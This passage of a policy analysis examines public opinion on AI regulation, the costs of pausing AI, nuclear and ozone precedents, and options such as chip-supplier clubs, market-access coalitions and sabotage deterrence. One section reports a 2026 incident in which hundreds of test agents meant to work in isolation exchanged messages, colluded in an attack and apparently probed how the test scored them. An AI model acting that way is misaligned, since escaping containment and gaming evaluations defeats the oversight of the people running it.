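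Finucane and colleagues think people judge a technology by a general good or bad feeling about it, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic. In another experiment, 54 Australian students rated 23 items such as cars and pesticides. When they had about five seconds per item, the average correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37, where −1 means one always falls as the other rises and 0 means no relationship. When they could take their time, it was −0.12. So the link between perceived risk and benefit is probably stronger among people answering a quick survey than among members of a government committee who study the subject for months.

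*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment on the three technologies with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how each text about risk changed people's ratings of benefit, and vice versa.

| Subject of the text | Rating that the text did not discuss | Average change on the 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Large benefits | Risk | −0.62 |
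| Small benefits | Risk | −0.14, though the theory predicts a rise |
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |

Hearing about a technology's benefits made people see less risk in it, but hearing about its risks had a larger effect on how beneficial they thought it was. If AI follows the same pattern, news of a serious accident might make people doubt its usefulness more than news of a medical discovery would make them doubt its dangers. Efendic and colleagues note that neither experiment proves that feelings cause this link between perceived risk and benefit. People might instead reason that regulators would not allow a useful technology to be very dangerous.

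For AI itself, the evidence is only correlational. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), perceived risk and perceived benefit had a correlation of −0.52 across 71 statements about AI. But some of that correlation reflects real differences between uses. Participants rated misuse by criminals as the greatest risk and medical diagnosis as the greatest benefit, and they had good reason to do so even without a mental shortcut. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports an inverse link among AI experts too. For both experts and the public, perceived benefits influenced the overall opinion of AI more than perceived risks did.

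Even on generous assumptions, the effect on support for restraint would be small. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey in which 1,099 Americans rated AI's risks and their support for slowing it down, both on seven-point scales. The correlation was 0.60, and one extra point of perceived risk went with about 0.58 points more support for a slowdown. Suppose this link is entirely causal, and that praising AI's benefits lowers its perceived risk as much as praising the three older technologies did. The fall of 0.62 on a 10-point scale is equivalent to about 0.41 on a seven-point scale, so support for a slowdown would fall by:

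0.41 × 0.58 ≈ 0.24

Average support would drop from 4.79 to 4.55, which is still above the neutral point of 4.

### Do people who use AI oppose limits on it?

The best evidence on users comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults conducted between 16 June and 19 July. It defines heavy users as people who used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month.

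| Opinion | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the United States will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI's impact on the United States will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| The government has done too much to regulate AI | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Heavy users were three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to have a positive impact, but most of them still wanted more regulation. The two groups differed by eight points on whether there was "too little" regulation, but this gap could be due to chance because the survey included only 253 non-users. Heavy users were also less likely than non-users to think the government had done too much.

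Other surveys have found similar results. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of American adults who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. Yet 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Nearly half of daily users were worried about AI, about the same share as among all adults. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* reports that most people with a favourable view of AI also want more regulation.

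Trust in AI and support for rules don't seem to move together either. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Republicans who trusted AI to act in the public interest rose from 45% to 56%, while the share of Democrats who did fell from 56% to 44%. By then, 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted strict regulation, so the parties were 12 points apart on trust but only five points apart on regulation.

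*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that support for legal rules depends largely on whether people think existing policy is adequate. So someone who likes AI may still want more rules because there are so few, and might change their mind once governments have passed several laws.

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) provides the main evidence that users resist limits. In this May survey, 18% of Americans said they used AI several times a day. They trusted the head of an AI company more than their member of Congress to judge AI regulation, by 44% to 34%. Two thirds of them supported a local AI data centre, but in the Annenberg survey, only 17% of heavy users supported new data centres in their area.

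The different definitions of heavy use can't explain this gap alone. About a third of the Annenberg respondents were heavy users. If roughly half of them used AI several times a day, and two thirds of that half supported a data centre, then at least 33% of all heavy users would support one. The samples and question wording probably matter too. Washington AI Network released its survey on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. People can also trust a chief executive's judgment and still support regulation, since several chief executives have asked for it.

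None of these surveys shows whether using AI changes people's opinions. People who distrust AI may avoid it, which would make users more favourable to AI on average even if using it changed nobody's mind. A better study would give some randomly chosen non-users a good AI assistant for six months, then compare their views on regulation with those of the other non-users.

### What happens when people hear about the costs of restraint?

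In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants first read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. They then chose between pairs of invented proposals, which varied at random in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, put the government or companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally.

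Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, even though they had just read about AI's benefits. Their preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large. Everyone read about the benefits, so the experiment doesn't show how much reading about them weakened support for safety. Participants also weren't told what they might have to give up for a safety rule.

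Differences between countries partly support the idea that seeing benefits in AI weakens support for restraint. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to be statistically significant in China. Chinese and Indian respondents are also among the most positive about AI in other surveys. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in these countries care more about growth. But seven countries are too few to rule out other explanations, and general support for regulating AI was higher in China than in Germany.

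Support for international rules was weakest in China and the United States, the two countries an inspecting body would need most. Chinese participants preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and participants in the other five countries preferred international rules.

Americans seem to be put off more by losing national control than by losing AI's benefits. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,036 people by Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control. An international body that inspects AI development would require that, so support for it may be closer to 34%.

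Competition with China also makes voters less certain. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether the bigger risk was lightly regulated AI or strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Of those surveyed, 43% chose lightly regulated AI, a third chose strict rules, and 23% weren't sure.

### Do politicians act on what voters think about AI?

American policy would be much stricter if it followed public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg find that the American approach fits public preferences, including those of Americans, less well than any other approach they compare. Public opinion fits government policy better in China, where people see AI as beneficial and prefer national rules, but Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections.

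American politicians can ignore the public on AI partly because so few voters treat it as a priority. Neither party has an obvious advantage on the issue. Navigator Research finds that only 23% trust Democrats more to handle it and 25% trust Republicans more, so a politician who took it up early could gain some votes.

AI came up before the midterm elections of November 2026, though mostly in ways that have little to do with frontier development. In the Washington AI Network survey, 70% of Americans were concerned about AI-generated fake videos and images in the election. If they learned that a candidate had used AI to write speeches or advertisements, 41% would be less likely to support that candidate and 17% would be more likely. A candidate could respond to these concerns without discussing frontier development, by promising a law against fake videos and writing speeches without AI.

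Data centres are the exception because they are part of frontier development and voters can see them. Annenberg found that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between its spring and summer surveys, while the share who wanted more regulation of AI hardly changed. A politician might therefore gain more votes by opposing a nearby data centre than by supporting an international body. Local opposition could slow the largest training runs, but companies could build elsewhere, including in other countries.

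Benefits can weaken this opposition if they are local and concrete. In the Washington AI Network survey, 47% opposed a data centre in their community and 34% supported it. When the data centre came with a package of benefits and protections, including lower electricity bills, 500 jobs, school funding and limits on water use, opposition fell to 24% and support rose to 50%. No single benefit was enough. This shows that some people will drop their objections in return for something useful, but here they were offered benefits such as cheaper electricity and jobs rather than AI itself.

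Politicians also have their own reasons to value AI. A company that produces the same goods with fewer workers may become more profitable, and a finance minister may welcome the growth while voters fear for their jobs. When Annenberg asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one. On jobs, 58% expected harm and 12% expected improvement. Quinnipiac University polling found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in about a year.

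AI's military value makes governments even more reluctant to accept limits, and that value depends little on whether the public likes chatbots. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Chinese computer scientist Wen Gao, who called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in an official newspaper. It also cites a Chinese position paper on global AI governance that supports general principles but warns against any framework that might hold back China's progress.

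Politicians and officials may also think differently about AI because of their social position. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Many senior officials belong to this group. However, the group was more inclined to put governments in charge instead of companies.

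### How does dependence on AI raise the cost of a pause?

Suppose a hospital uses AI to write up 2,000 consultations a day, saving ten minutes on each. If the system stopped, staff would need an extra 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 full-time employees. In the first month, the hospital might still employ the people who used to do the write-ups. After three years, it would have to hire and train new ones, so a stoppage would be much more disruptive.

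A pause in training new models would cause none of this, because the hospital could keep using the model it has and would only miss out on improvements. Dependence matters more if governments want to withdraw a model that people already use, or to limit total computing power, which would also affect inference. An agreement that restricted only the largest training runs could avoid most of the disruption and would probably be easier to defend to voters.

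This kind of dependence is growing. Rutgers found that 44% of employed Americans used AI for work in summer 2026, up from 32% in late 2024, and that 31% of employed adults said their job required it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed. Withdrawing a dangerous model therefore becomes harder the longer governments wait.

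Dependence also gives governments a reason to want oversight, since an AI failure does more damage when hospitals and power companies rely on it.

### Would people have to see the harm first?

Governments have restricted useful technologies before, but the harm was usually easier to recognise. Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in a Chatham House commentary, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, that a deep fear of nuclear war was one of the main reasons states created the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown this fear was justified. By contrast, Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk posed by AI", and worried that hypothetical catastrophes were distracting people from harms AI was already causing.

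Visible harm was not enough to produce nuclear inspections, however. The Baruch Plan failed within two years of Hiroshima. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public anger about fallout grew. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took until 1963 to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

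The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more hopeful precedent, because it restricted chemicals that most people found useful and harmless in daily life. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and powered spray cans, and were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Under the protocol, governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss.

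Substitutes made this much easier, although not all of them were ready. Manufacturers already had other gases for spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop other replacements in about five years if there was a market for them. The protocol helped create that market. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a later fund paid poorer countries to switch. Every UN member has since joined.

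Substitutes exist for some uses of AI too. A specialised program can look for tumours in X-rays without being able to write malicious code, so a limit on the largest general-purpose models need not end medical AI. But a less capable AI model is worse at many of the tasks its users value, whereas a refrigerator with a new coolant cools as well as before. A government that wants the most capable system in order to stay ahead of a rival would not accept a weaker one.

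The Montreal Protocol was also easier to check than an agreement on AI would be. Countries report their own production and use, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, and they later traced most of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese government took action.

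### Did the incidents of 2026 change this?

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 began as a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack, and it gave officials a real example of AI agents escaping human control. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

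These incidents weaken Afina and Lewis's argument but don't refute it. They show that agents can cause harm nobody asked for and that a leading company can fail to contain them, but not that AI could kill large numbers of people. A sceptic could reasonably see the breach as a security failure that better containment would prevent. Someone more worried could reply that the same failure would be far more dangerous with more capable agents, but that is an extrapolation, whereas Hiroshima showed directly what an atomic bomb could do.

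Afina and Lewis also argued that AI would be hard to contain because it is software that people use everywhere, and the breach has not changed that. They preferred an approval process like the one for new medicines, and an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research. The UN's scientific panel on AI is fairly close to such a body.

The incidents affected what some officials said. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models mentions recent cases of AI systems going rogue, along with warnings from scientists and company leaders. But it came two months after the breach. In between, a former Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and several company leaders called for slower development, so it is hard to say how much the breach contributed. The breach did not persuade the United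 States or China to sign.

By November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments for talks on AI rather than limits. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked them to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI's risks, dpa-AFX reports. He said AI systems were behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate", but that the aim was "not to stop innovation or spread fear". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread faster, especially in developing countries.

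The effect on public opinion is even less clear. The Annenberg survey ended on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and one day before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Rutgers interviewed people between 5 July and 1 August and found that 30% were angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024, but the increase could have happened at any time since then.

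Annenberg could provide a much better answer, because 1,241 people took part in both its spring and summer surveys. Interviewing the same people again would show whether those who had heard about the breach changed their views more than those who had not. But a shift in opinion would matter to politicians only if AI became important enough to affect how people vote.

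## Which smaller arrangements are easier to build, and what do they leave out?

Governments that can't create an inspection body acceptable to both the US and China could still make narrower arrangements. They could keep unsafe models out of their markets, sell chips only to countries with good rules, or offer AI to countries that accept limits. A state could also threaten to sabotage a rival's project, which requires no agreement. These options differ in who has to agree, what needs verifying, and what happens if a major power stays out.

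### Making market access depend on safety rules

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. Many signed a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies among the signatories.

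The list of signatories soon grew. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. At the AI safety summit in Barbados, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reports. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion.

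Under the Call, developers promise to disclose what their models can do and to build ways of shutting them down, "including during training and internal use". They also promise to support tests by independent evaluators, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. Both groups agree to publish test results in a standard format. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggests this could make companies' vague warnings about their own models easier to compare.

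Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models among the efforts it builds on, but does not repeat that call's request for an international institution. Its signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This may be why France, Britain and Japan signed it after not signing the earlier call.

The Paris Call is not binding and sets no common limit on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce it. Macron has since suggested a way in his message to the Barbados summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to get access to markets. The Call contains no such condition.

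A coalition of countries could make access to its markets conditional on following safety rules, which would give developers a reason to accept some of them. Suppose a developer has revenue of $48 billion a year, a fifth of it from the coalition's countries. It would accept outside testing that cost $500 million a year, because leaving those countries would cost it $9.6 billion. But a limit on training might lose it customers everywhere. If we ignore the cost of serving each market, the company would do better to leave if the limit cost it more than a quarter of its revenue in the rest of the world. If the coalition grew until it provided 35% of the company's revenue, that threshold would rise to 54%. A coalition can therefore demand audits much more easily than a slowdown, and it can demand much more as it gains members.

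The European Union already has this kind of power. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines for these companies go up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the developer in the example could be fined up to about $1.4 billion.

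A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has stricter duties, unless it can show that the model poses no "systemic risk". It must look for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Most frontier models are well above this threshold, so the Commission can legally examine almost any frontier model sold in Europe without permission from the US or Chinese government.

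This is closer to an inspecting body than anything at the UN. But the Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, and a company can keep its best model out of Europe and use it internally to develop the next one. A coalition could close the second gap by making the Paris Call's promise about training and internal use a legal condition for selling any product. Somebody would then have to check, mostly in US data centres, that developers kept the promise.

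The American government could also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In June 2026 his administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). A coalition has less power to shut out American models if its banks and hospitals depend on them and Washington can cut off access first. Macron said American companies would lose value if their customers could lose access so suddenly, so threatening to cut off access would hurt both sides.

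Members of the coalition also have their own ambitions in AI. On 3 December, less than a month after the Paris Call, Macron said of Europe's competition with the United States and China, "we want to win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). He may see no conflict between this goal and the Call, since a company can race and still let outsiders test its models. But a European government that hopes to catch up has little reason to support a limit on the speed of AI development.

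### A club of chip suppliers

Companies need chips to train a model, even one they never sell in Europe. Belfield proposes two linked institutions that would make use of this dependence. An International AI Agency would certify countries that regulate frontier AI properly, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without a certificate from importing advanced AI chips.

The agency would at first deal mainly with national regulators, who would supervise the companies. Each country would require developers to assess the risks before a large training run, protect their model weights and report how they use their data centres. Countries might eventually require developers to get permission before releasing a model. A company that refused to comply would not be allowed to collect enough chips for a frontier run.

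Belfield would build both the agency and the chip agreement in stages. The agency would start with shared tests of frontier models and the existing network of safety institutes. Countries would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would monitor whether they kept them. It would try out inspections of data centres only after that. The chip agreement would start with identification numbers and a registry, then add records of each change of owner, random audits and security features in the chips.

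Belfield expects all this to take years or even decades, which may be too slow. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, after five years it will be 1/243 of what it was. Belfield acknowledges that such progress would greatly weaken the case for these institutions.

Nuclear suppliers have used a similar condition. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 they agreed that countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers could buy reactors and fuel only if they put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which the United States wanted as a partner. So suppliers can agree on a condition and apply it for years, but they may take a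 long time to agree and may exempt an important partner.

A chip club would need fewer members than a world treaty, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control most of the important steps in making the most advanced chips. These countries would have to verify where the chips went and whether the certified regulators were doing their jobs. That is a lot of work, but the burden of proof would fall on the buyer, since a buyer that refused inspection would get no more chips.

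The club would not work without the United States. Taiwan depends on it for weapons, so it would be very unlikely to risk that relationship by refusing to make chips for American companies until their government earned a certificate. The United States would probably end up judging its own regulation, while other countries would need its approval.

The club could go ahead without China, but China would keep building its own chips. China would be tempted to join only if it believed that good regulation would earn it access to American chips, and that access would become less attractive as Chinese manufacturers improved.

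The United States is already organising suppliers for a different purpose. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that nine governments agreed in November to identify and protect AI technologies and supply chains exposed to risks involving China. Such a group could exchange customs records and information about smugglers, which a chip registry would also need. But Belfield's agreement would admit China if it regulated frontier AI well, while the November accord is meant to protect against China, so Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a safety certificate from the same governments.

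### Offering access in return for restraint

Sharing benefits might win over countries that have little to lose from a market ban or a chip shortage. Members could receive computing time, the use of models they could not build, and early warnings about weaknesses in their software. Like the IAEA, Belfield's agency would promote research and access as well as monitor safeguards.

Even rich countries want such an offer. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called it a mutual interest that Europeans can "safely use the best AI models". Macron urged the United States not to keep those models to itself. The United States could therefore ask for a lot in return, such as common safety rules or access to foreign data centres.

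Countries that can't rely on access may build their own models. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) supports a plan for mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together, and warns that those without models or computing hardware will have to choose "between dependence and weakness". In autumn 2026, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian AI company Cohere. These projects could make the world less dependent on two countries, but they also add competitors, which usually made a disaster more likely in the 2013 model of an AI race. If reliable access persuaded some of these countries not to compete, it could make everyone safer, including the country that provided it.

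Access can also spread the danger it is meant to control, as it did with the reactor Canada supplied to India. Cybersecurity is the clearest example in AI. According to the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, France and the Paris Peace Forum convened a discussion of how to share the benefits of AI in cybersecurity fairly. A poor country's hospitals need a model that finds flaws in their software before criminals do, but the same model can find flaws in the software of a neighbouring country's hospitals. If 20 governments received it, all 20 could defend and attack more effectively.

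The provider can reduce this risk by keeping the weights and letting members use the model over the internet. It can then refuse dangerous requests, keep records and cut off a member that breaks the rules. But a government would be reckless to reorganise its hospitals around a system that a foreign president can switch off, which can happen quickly, as Anthropic's customers learned in June. Yet if nobody could end a member's access, the threat of losing it would not deter members from breaking the rules.

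As a compromise, a suspended member could keep the models it already uses and lose only the newer ones. Several countries could also decide on suspensions together, so that the United States could not end access over an unrelated trade dispute. This would require the United States to give up some control over its companies' products.

A benefits programme could start without China, but China could offer a rival one. Chinese companies publish capable open models, and WAICO requires no inspections. Governments that only want access would choose the programme with lighter conditions.

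### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that rivals restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

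Suppose American spies discover that China is close to an AI system that could give it lasting military dominance. The United States would first try to slow the project secretly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the computers or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. China could do the same to an American project. If each expects this response, neither has much to gain by starting such a project.

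Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers already deter each other from seeking dominance in AI, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to make this deterrence more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also suggest inspections carried out partly by AI, which could reassure a rival without revealing secrets.

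This proposal is attractive because no state has to sign a treaty or admit inspectors. It also provides a way to penalize states that can veto UN sanctions. But it relies on spies instead of inspectors, and on sabotage being effective.

Suppose the United States would notice 80% of secret Chinese projects in time, and sabotage would stop 80% of those. A project would then have a 36% chance of escaping. Take the earlier payoffs, in which mutual restraint is worth 3, an ordinary race is worth 1 and a decisive lead is worth 10. If a failed project leads to an ordinary race, starting one is worth:

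0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 10 ≈ 4.2

This is more than 3, so the threat fails. If a lead were worth only 4, starting the project would be worth about 2.1, which is less than 3, and the threat would be enough. Deterrence, like inspection, works worst when leaders believe the winner takes everything.

Detection may also become harder. Better algorithms shrink the data centre that a dangerous project needs, and a decisive advance could come from researchers improving code on ordinary servers. Even spies with full access would have to judge what counts as a bid for dominance. Under MAIM, a state would have to act before its rival had done any harm, on evidence that could fit a commercial product, whereas mutual assured destruction calls for a response only after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable.

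False alarms could therefore be common. Suppose 5 of every 100 large training runs are bids for dominance. If intelligence analysts flag 4 of them but also flag 10 of the 95 ordinary runs, 10 of the 14 flagged runs will be harmless. An attack on any of those 10 could start a conflict over a harmless run.

Sabotage may also achieve only a delay. If an attack interrupted a 17-day training run in which the developer saved the weights 1,000 times, the developer would lose less than half an hour of training, plus the time needed for repairs. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 of the machines Iran used to enrich uranium. The attack did not start a war, but Iran replaced the machines and later installed thousands more.

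Bombing would do more lasting damage, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Either country's leader might therefore doubt that the other would bomb a data centre, and go ahead with the project. A leader who believed the threat might move the project underground or hurry to finish it. Deterrence would probably be most useful for encouraging governments to accept inspection, since a government that expected an attack would have a reason to prove that its data centres were harmless.

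### Can small steps grow into inspection?

Two smaller arrangements are already under way. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and safety institutes in several countries share methods for testing models. The table compares both with the larger proposals.

| Arrangement | Who must agree | What it makes easier | What it leaves unsolved | If a major power stays out |
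|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-access coalition | Countries with enough customers | Gives companies a reason to accept audits | Secret, military and internal models | The US could retaliate or withhold its models |
| Chip club | The main chip-supplying countries | Penalises states that refuse inspection | Existing chips, better algorithms and American self-restraint | Fails without the US; China builds its own chips |
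| Benefit sharing | Countries and companies with the best models | Gives poorer countries a reason to join | Competition between the leaders, and misuse | China could offer access with fewer conditions |
| Threat of sabotage | Nobody | Needs no inspectors or UN vote | Detection, false alarms and the risk of war | It needs no members, but smaller states have little power |
| Incident channel | Two governments are enough | Reduces the chance that an accident looks like an attack | Secret development | The US–China channel needs both |
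| Shared testing | Safety institutes and developers | Gives countries common evidence about risks | Undisclosed models and limits on development | Its models may go untested |

Optimists can point to small arrangements that led to stronger ones. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that committed them to little beyond research and cooperation. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* offers the 1955 Geneva conference as a model for a new AI forum. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear energy there, two years before the IAEA opened and long before its inspectors gained their present powers.

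Shared testing could help in a similar way. Institutes that work together have to develop common definitions, train staff and set up secure places to examine a rival's model, all of which inspectors will need. OpenAI's proposal to link safety institutes has the same advantage. Britain wants to put AI near the top of the agenda when it leads the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and has offered the expertise of its AI Security Institute. The G20 includes the United States and China, so British officials could at least try to get the two countries to agree on a few tests.

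Nuclear testing is a good example for people who are pessimistic about smaller agreements. In the early 1960s the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for secret underground explosions, and the Soviet Union offered three. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests. Once the visible problem of fallout had shrunk, the public paid less attention, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Countries did not finish negotiating a full ban until 1996, and it has never taken effect. An agreement that stopped AI agents from escaping could similarly make people feel safe while companies went on to build more dangerous systems.

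The AI summits also show that later steps can be weaker than earlier ones. The first, in 2023, focused on the risks of frontier AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the official programme had so little room for security threats and company safety plans that researchers presented them in hotels around the city, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Macron used that summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

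The incident channel seems especially easy to mistake for progress. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* points out that neither the US nor China has said what kind of incident would justify using it. The article also warns that talks between the two countries could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else. Other governments don't always push hard for an alternative. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders, but that his AI minister pointed to domestic laws when reporters asked whether Canada was taking the lead internationally.

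Both outcomes are possible, and the design of the first step probably matters. Shared testing is more likely to grow than an incident channel, because inspectors could use the methods and facilities it creates. A phone channel creates little besides some trust. It could achieve more if the two governments agreed to investigate any serious incident jointly, with experts from both countries examining the failed system's records. The country responsible could choose where the records were examined and remove unrelated secrets first, and the investigation would cover one event that both sides already knew about. But experts would still be looking at a rival's AI records, which no government has yet agreed to allow.
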